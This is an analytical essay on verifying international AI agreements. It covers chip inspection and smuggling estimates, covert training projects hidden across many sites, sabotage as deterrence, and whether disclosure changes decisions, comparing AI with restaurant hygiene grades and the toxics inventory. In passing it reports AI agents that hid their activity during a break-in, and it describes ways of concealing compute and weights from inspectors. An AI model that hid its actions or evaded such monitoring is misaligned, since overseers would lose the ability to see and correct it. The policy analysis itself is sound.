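According to *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman is much less optimistic in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman notes that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, though the scenario has almost all the world's AI compute under inspection about three years later.

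Friedman also rejects Plan A's claim that its verification is "trustless". The two governments would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring devices and the people who settle disputes. If engineers fail to deliver the devices, states could use a cruder method that Barnett suggests, switching off their chips and letting rival inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would be much easier to check, but nobody could use the chips.

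### Could inspectors find 98.5% of the chips?

The AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips is hard to reconcile with the scale of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

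If inspectors could miss at most 1.5% of those 2 million chips, they could miss only 30,000. Even if they found every chip that China had bought legally or made itself, they would still have to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones. The search would depend on sales records, which smuggled chips often lack.

Outsiders are also very unsure how many chips there are. Epoch AI's highest figure is more than five times its lowest. The think tank CNAS (2025) earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Inspectors who don't know how many chips there should be cannot easily tell when they have found 98.5% of them.

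However, smuggled chips still need power and buildings, and many may be in large data centres that satellites can find. A Chinese government that wanted the deal could also order the chips' owners to declare them. The estimate is therefore more plausible if China cooperates than if it wants to cheat, though Plan A is supposed to work in both cases.

A percentage can also be falsely reassuring, because the same percentage amounts to more chips as the world's stock grows. The next table applies 1.5% to several totals, all in H100-equivalents. The world figure for 2025 is a minimum. Barnett writes that most AI chips are in American data centres, so the world total must be more than twice China's.

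| Stock of AI chips | Total | Missing 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| China, end of 2025 | About 2 million | 30,000 |
| World, end of 2025 | More than 4 million | More than 60,000 |
| World, start of 2029 in *AI 2040* | About 200 million | 3 million |

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. The number of missing chips would be within that range even on the 2025 figures, and well above it on the 2029 figures. An H100 can do up to about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model.

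By 2029, inspectors could meet the 98.5% target without finding any of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, because even 1.6 million chips would be only 0.8% of the scenario's world total. The inspectors could therefore meet the target and still miss enough hidden chips to train a frontier model.

### How long a covert project would take

Plan A does not depend on finding every chip. Alexander reports that a covert project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion (in which AI improves itself very rapidly) and gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

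In the scenario *AI 2040*, AI development pauses about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Covert projects could read nearly all the published research, so one reader was baffled that they would need more than ten years to do the last year's work. One of the scenario's authors replied that compute drives progress and a covert project would have very little of it. The scenario gives the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while open AI research would have about half of the world's 200 million, or 200 times as much.

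The 500,000 chips are only a sixth of the 3 million that would be missing worldwide. The figures are consistent if the project belongs to one country that holds about a sixth of the world's chips and hides 1.5% of them. If a single project had all 3 million, its handicap would be about 33-fold.

Better algorithms could make up for missing chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A covert project that got the full benefit of a threefold yearly improvement would overcome a 200-fold compute handicap in just under five years. With a sixtyfold yearly improvement, it would need about 16 months. The handicap would last a decade only if efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 or less each year.

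This calculation overstates the covert project's prospects in some ways. The project would also need skilled staff and chips for experiments, and it could not easily replace broken chips. Some new methods work only at a scale it could not reach. But the calculation shows that the decade depends heavily on slowing algorithmic progress well below its past rate, or on keeping much of that progress from the covert project. Plan A tries to slow progress, but it would publish nearly all research, which makes it harder to keep advances from the covert project.

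The authors also expect someone to discover the project. The same author thought it very likely that governments would detect a project of that size, and was more confident about 2040, when the scenario assumes better lie detectors and ways to monitor AI without exposing private data. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 500,000 H100s would need about 700 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal in one place. Spread across 50 sites, they would need only 14 megawatts at each. A state's ability to hide them therefore depends partly on whether it could train a model across many sites.

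### How governments could lose sight of AI

Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they should. His institute, MIRI, wants an international agreement to hold off superintelligence, but the question also matters to a government that only wants to keep the option of restraint. He lists 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, including several that would make AI projects harder to see.

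The spread of chips is the most straightforward obstacle to verification. Smuggling keeps chips out of official records, and legal sales are also increasing the number in smaller countries. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Negotiations could therefore make chips harder to track before inspections began, unless governments had already started counting them.

Distributed training would let a developer combine many clusters, each too small to need inspection. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish better ways to do it. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or by inspecting smaller clusters, but the second option means inspecting many more owners. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent state might disguise it.

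Progress in algorithms weakens any limit on compute. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and efficiency triples every year, training the same model will take about 100 chips a little over six years from now. At a sixtyfold yearly improvement, this would happen in about 20 months. Inspectors can watch data centres with 100,000 chips, but they could hardly watch every room that might hold 100. Alexander accepts this limit for Plan A, writing that this kind of deal becomes impossible once people can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware.

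Governments could restrict research to slow this down. Barnett suggests tracking the researchers who can advance the frontier, who are still relatively few, and interviewing them regularly about their work. That would be less useful if AI systems did most of the research. By August 2026, AI already led 26% of Anthropic's research.

The last problem is that a government could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove this to its rivals, because developers save many copies of a model's weights during training. Anyone with a hidden copy could run it on a few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor far smaller clusters than they would to detect training. Barnett therefore thinks it would be much easier to stop states from training such a model than to contain it afterwards.

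He considers most of these changes hard to undo. Algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse, but a state that refuses inspections could change its mind. He points out that the superpowers accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and thinks leaders might accept inspections again if they came to fear a race to catastrophe. Friedman doubts that such fear would be enough, because Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to a stronger one that foreigners could inspect.

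Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. He concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, that reasoning could justify almost any restriction at any time, but the measures he proposes first are modest. He would have new chips report their location, and he would encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy chips. The United States and China could also tell each other where their major data centres are and what their internal models can do. These steps would help even a government that never wanted to stop AI development, because it would know more about its rivals.

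### Sabotage as a substitute for inspection

Some strategists think rival states can restrain each other without inspections. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state that saw a rival approaching a dangerous lead would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps first with a cyberattack and, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected sabotage if it did not. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that such threats work only if states can reliably observe one another's progress.

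AI projects are harder for rival states to check than battleships or missile silos, which spies could count. A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or training a superintelligence, and a better algorithm could bring a developer close to superintelligence without any new buildings. US officials already struggle to learn what American companies have built. They would know less about a secret Chinese project, and the Chinese government would have similar trouble with an American one.

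Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Suppose also that an intelligence agency would detect this 80% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when no breakthrough was close. About 70% of its alarms would then be false, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually start a conflict for no reason. If the government waited for better evidence, it might act too late, and its rival would have less reason to fear an attack.

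An attack might also fail to remove the danger. Bombing a data centre destroys the chips, but a copy of the weights could survive elsewhere on a few hard drives. The attackers would have to know where the copies were, and Barnett's argument about deletion suggests that they could not be sure.

Plan A would combine inspections with a threat of this kind by placing each country's new data centres where the other could destroy them. Friedman fears that this would tempt a government to seize or destroy the data centres within its reach during a false alarm, or to use its own before it lost them. Inspections would reduce that risk for declared data centres, but governments would still have to rely on spies and whistleblowers to learn about undeclared ones.

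## Whether better information changes decisions

An inspector or a spy can tell a government that an AI project has become dangerous, but cannot make the government act. People who favour more visibility disagree about who should see what, but nearly all assume that someone who sees a danger will act on it. The cases for embedded evaluators, disclosure laws and Plan A all depend on this assumption.

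### From a fact to a decision

Information changes a decision only if it arrives in time, somebody understands it, it reaches a person with authority, and that person has a reason to act.

Better information may not change decisions if it arrives too late, is hard to interpret, or reaches people who lack the power or incentive to act on it. A Californian official had already said that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in when evidence emerged that the agents had hidden their activity. Since 1987, American factories have had to publish how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release, but the Transparency Policy Project notes that these figures did not help citizens judge how poisonous a release was or how exposed they were to it. California's emergency office receives summaries of the risks from companies' internal models, but it has no power to stop a model and can show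 the summaries to very few people. Before 1998, restaurant owners in Los Angeles could see that their kitchens were dirty, but they earned no more by cleaning them.

The weakest step limits how much improving the others can help. Suppose each of the four steps works 80% of the time once the earlier ones have worked. Information then changes the decision 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and a disclosure law that ensured the information always arrived promptly would raise that to 51%. If the person in charge acts only 20% of the time, the 41% falls to about 10%, and perfecting the other three steps would raise it only to 20%.

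### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Four weeks later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the results.

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards. Inspectors visited at random times, and cities within the county made the cards compulsory on different dates, which helped to separate the effect of the cards from other trends. Compulsory cards raised the average score by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards,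 revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. An A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to the average restaurant.

Scores rose almost as much (3.25 points) where restaurants could choose whether to display the card. Jin and Leslie warned that owners may have been preparing for a compulsory rule, so the result may not show that voluntary disclosure works on its own.

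Jin and Leslie also reported that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. They used this result to answer the concern that inspectors might have become more generous once their grades affected a restaurant's income. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that the evidence does not support the health result. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the cards appeared. Admissions fell across the region as the outbreak faded, and the original method detected the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

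Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained in their reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of the south was insignificant. They suggested that the cards might also have benefited neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the drop appeared across ten counties in the first quarter of 1998. Most restaurants in Los Angeles had no card by then, so the outbreak explains the drop much better.

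Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still show that customers responded to the cards and that somebody's behaviour changed, though it is less clear whose. Scores rose by 8 points when the county altered its scoring form in July 1997, presumably without any improvement in cleanliness, and a similar system in San Diego led to grade inflation, according to the Transparency Policy Project. An AI company could likewise improve its published safety score either by becoming safer or by finding a more lenient evaluator.

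### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress required factories to report their toxic releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, but did not require them to reduce those releases. Reported releases still fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited the publicity.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, tested whether disclosure led oil refineries, which had reported some of the largest reductions, to cut their toxic releases. Bui linked each refinery's reports to census data on its production and its spending on pollution control. The refineries had become much cleaner, but the evidence pointed mainly to conventional regulation of other pollutants as the cause. Toxic releases fell where refineries spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, and where the rules on that pollution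 were stricter.

Earlier studies had found that polluters' share prices fell when the government published the data. Those studies treated the companies' results as independent, even though all the companies' data came out on the same day. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices. Bui thought disclosure most likely helped because state and local governments used the data to write and enforce stricter rules.

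Refineries are only one industry, and nobody measured toxic releases before 1987, so no study can compare pollution before and after the inventory began. The figures are also companies' own estimates, which the government barely checks. But *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a wider review of environmental law, reached a similar conclusion. It found that disclosure rules often fail to change behaviour, and that the most promising ones work through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or market pressure.

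### What AI has in common with them

| | Restaurant grades | Toxics inventory | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the information | County inspectors | The polluters | Mostly the developers |
| What readers get | One letter | Pounds of each chemical | Long technical reports, some with redactions |
| Who bears the harm | The customer reading the card | People living nearby | Possibly everyone, including people who never use AI |
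| What readers can do | Eat elsewhere | Press for stricter rules | Press for stricter rules |
| Cost of fixing the problem | Often small | Varies by plant | Possibly the lead over rivals |

Frontier AI has more in common with the inventory. A customer who dislikes a company's internal models can switch to another chatbot, but she is choosing between products and may get a worse one. *Information Disclosure Policy* describes the raw inventory as a massive dataset that takes significant expertise to interpret, so some states published their own analyses. Evaluators such as METR similarly interpret AI companies' reports.

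A single grade for AI developers would be easier to understand but would have its own problems. Leslie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that the lesson from restaurants would not apply everywhere. For example, health insurers' customers want different things, and insurers might try to raise their grades even where the criteria were a poor fit.

AI has an advantage over both cases. Los Angeles had about 20,000 restaurants, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator or a newspaper can follow all of them. They also depend on a small number of skilled researchers, who can quit if they dislike what they see.

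### Warnings and pauses in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

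Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. Few people are better informed than these two, and they agreed about the danger but made opposite decisions about working there. More information would probably have done little to change either decision.

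David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and called the company's culture "broken" in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He repeated the charge on the radio to Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. He argued that releasing models and then fixing their problems "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to have layers of protection like those at nuclear plants, and thought new rules alone would not be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage.

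Robinson, whose job was disclosure, judged that twelve published reports had not made OpenAI careful enough. OpenAI might have been more careless without them, but his account is a reason not to treat a good report as proof of good conduct.

These resignations drew a lot of attention, and OpenAI slowed down at around the same time, but the dates only partly support a link between the two.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What changed |
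|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitments to pause | Company policy, towards fewer limits |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some frontier training | Conduct |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Attention, and one researcher's career |
| 11 September | Reports say OpenAI's chief executive has discussed a joint pause with rivals | Stated intentions |
| Late September | OpenAI says it has paused training of its latest models | Conduct |
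| 3 October | Robinson publishes his essay | Attention |
| 10 November | The AI Futures Project shortens its forecasts | Belief |
| 18 November | Critics publish a statement on Anthropic | Attention |

OpenAI announced its first pause three weeks before Coxon resigned. By the time Robinson's essay appeared, it had also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and announced the September pause (The Korea Herald, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026). The essay therefore cannot have caused any of these decisions, although Robinson may have argued for caution inside the company before he left. Coxon's warning came too late to cause the August pause, but it may have contributed to the later decisions. It also came three days before the news that Sam Altman had raised a joint pause at a staff meeting. But *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui,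 2026) lists several other things that had happened by then, including security incidents, and notes that OpenAI was also short of computing power.

OpenAI explained its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety. Liu (2026) gives the most detailed account in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. It also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes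 of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of information about a danger changing a developer's conduct. But the information was mostly OpenAI's own, and the people who had it could also stop the training. Liu reports that some outsiders suspected the company of using safety to excuse a training run that was going badly. Investors were already disappointed by OpenAI's growth, so pausing was a large sacrifice if the run was going well, but little would have been given up if it was failing. The public had no way to tell how the run was going.

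Anthropic's change of policy in February went the other way. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Disclosure made that criticism possible, but the signers have no authority over Anthropic. They may have hoped to influence investors, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web. Bui's result for oil companies suggests that they can't rely on investors to respond.

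The AI Futures Project's forecasts are a clearer case of evidence changing beliefs. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo's earlier median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development a lot. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, the kind of effect METR had measured at Anthropic. Outsiders could hardly have made such an estimate without access to a company. However, the forecasters had already favoured a slowdown, and they were not the ones deciding whether to slow development.

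The people who could impose a slowdown may have other priorities. According to KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), Altman called for slower development, but President Trump resisted such calls and emphasised American leadership in AI. A few days before that report, Trump signed the White House Accord with AI companies, but its commitments are voluntary. Even nationalisation would not give the government a reason to slow development, though it would provide the information and authority to do so.

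### Watching research does not stop it

Some critics of Plan A want governments to ban new models. They argue that watching researchers closely and objecting to what they do is inadequate, because the research continues in the meantime. They also doubt that more evidence would persuade many people. Twenty years ago, most people who dismissed the danger did not believe that AI could become as powerful as it is now. Many of them have since seen that it can and are still not worried.

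That last argument is too pessimistic about evidence in general, since forecasters did change their minds in November. But those forecasters look for evidence and publish their mistakes, and regulators have less reason to do either. Plan A's appendix on how the plan could fail describes disasters in which the monitoring works but people explain away what they see. In these scenarios, regulators defer to the companies, or officials approve a weak safety case because they want the project to succeed.

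Besides publishing research, Plan A would let governments ban dangerous methods under a treaty. Cotra, who supports the plan, calls total research transparency the main way governments would decide what to regulate. The blogger 1a3orn sees this reliance on transparency as the plan's flaw. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, he argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute and how the United States and China could each destroy the other's computers, but includes almost nothing about how the two countries would settle a disagreement before it came to that.

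1a3orn takes an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning in 2031. The method would let an AI pick up new skills on the job and could be very lucrative, but it would also undermine the safety cases of the time, which depend on testing a model before anyone uses it. Because the research is public, experts around the world notice at once. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and independent assessors want to ban it. After a phone call in which the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other, Xi agrees to ban it if the United States does too.

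In this story the information arrives early, experts debate it in public, and it reaches the two most powerful people in the world. The outcome then depends on which of them can put more pressure on the other. Countries end up banning practices that most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. 1a3orn asks whether the plan, without a procedure for settling disputes, is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". He argues that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country does not automatically win.

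He also points out that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, because radar can detect a missile launch. Experts would have to infer the presence of a dangerous AI method, and they would disagree with one another. One government could also threaten the other's computers for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Leaders who foresaw this might refuse to sign an agreement.

Publication also makes the 2031 case harder, because covert projects can read the early results before Xi agrees to the ban. The scenario calls this a potentially huge gift to them.

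One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and decided to let governments handle disputes case by case. He invited 1a3orn to propose something better and said that even this loose arrangement would significantly improve on the status quo. The group was similarly modest when it announced *AI 2040*, calling it the "least bad plan" they know of.

The reply is convincing about information. If a Chinese company made the same discovery today, American officials might not hear of it until the company released a product, and they would have no agreed way to object. A shouting match in 2031 would be better. The reply is less convincing about the threat to destroy computers, which would create a danger that does not exist now. 1a3orn also answered that the missing procedure makes governments less likely to accept the plan, and that if they reject it, it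 won't improve on the status quo.

A standing rule might help. For example, the two countries could agree to suspend any disputed method for 90 days while a joint panel of scientists studied it. If the panel split along national lines, the countries would still need a way to decide, and 1a3orn expects that any procedure acceptable to one would tend to be unacceptable to the other.
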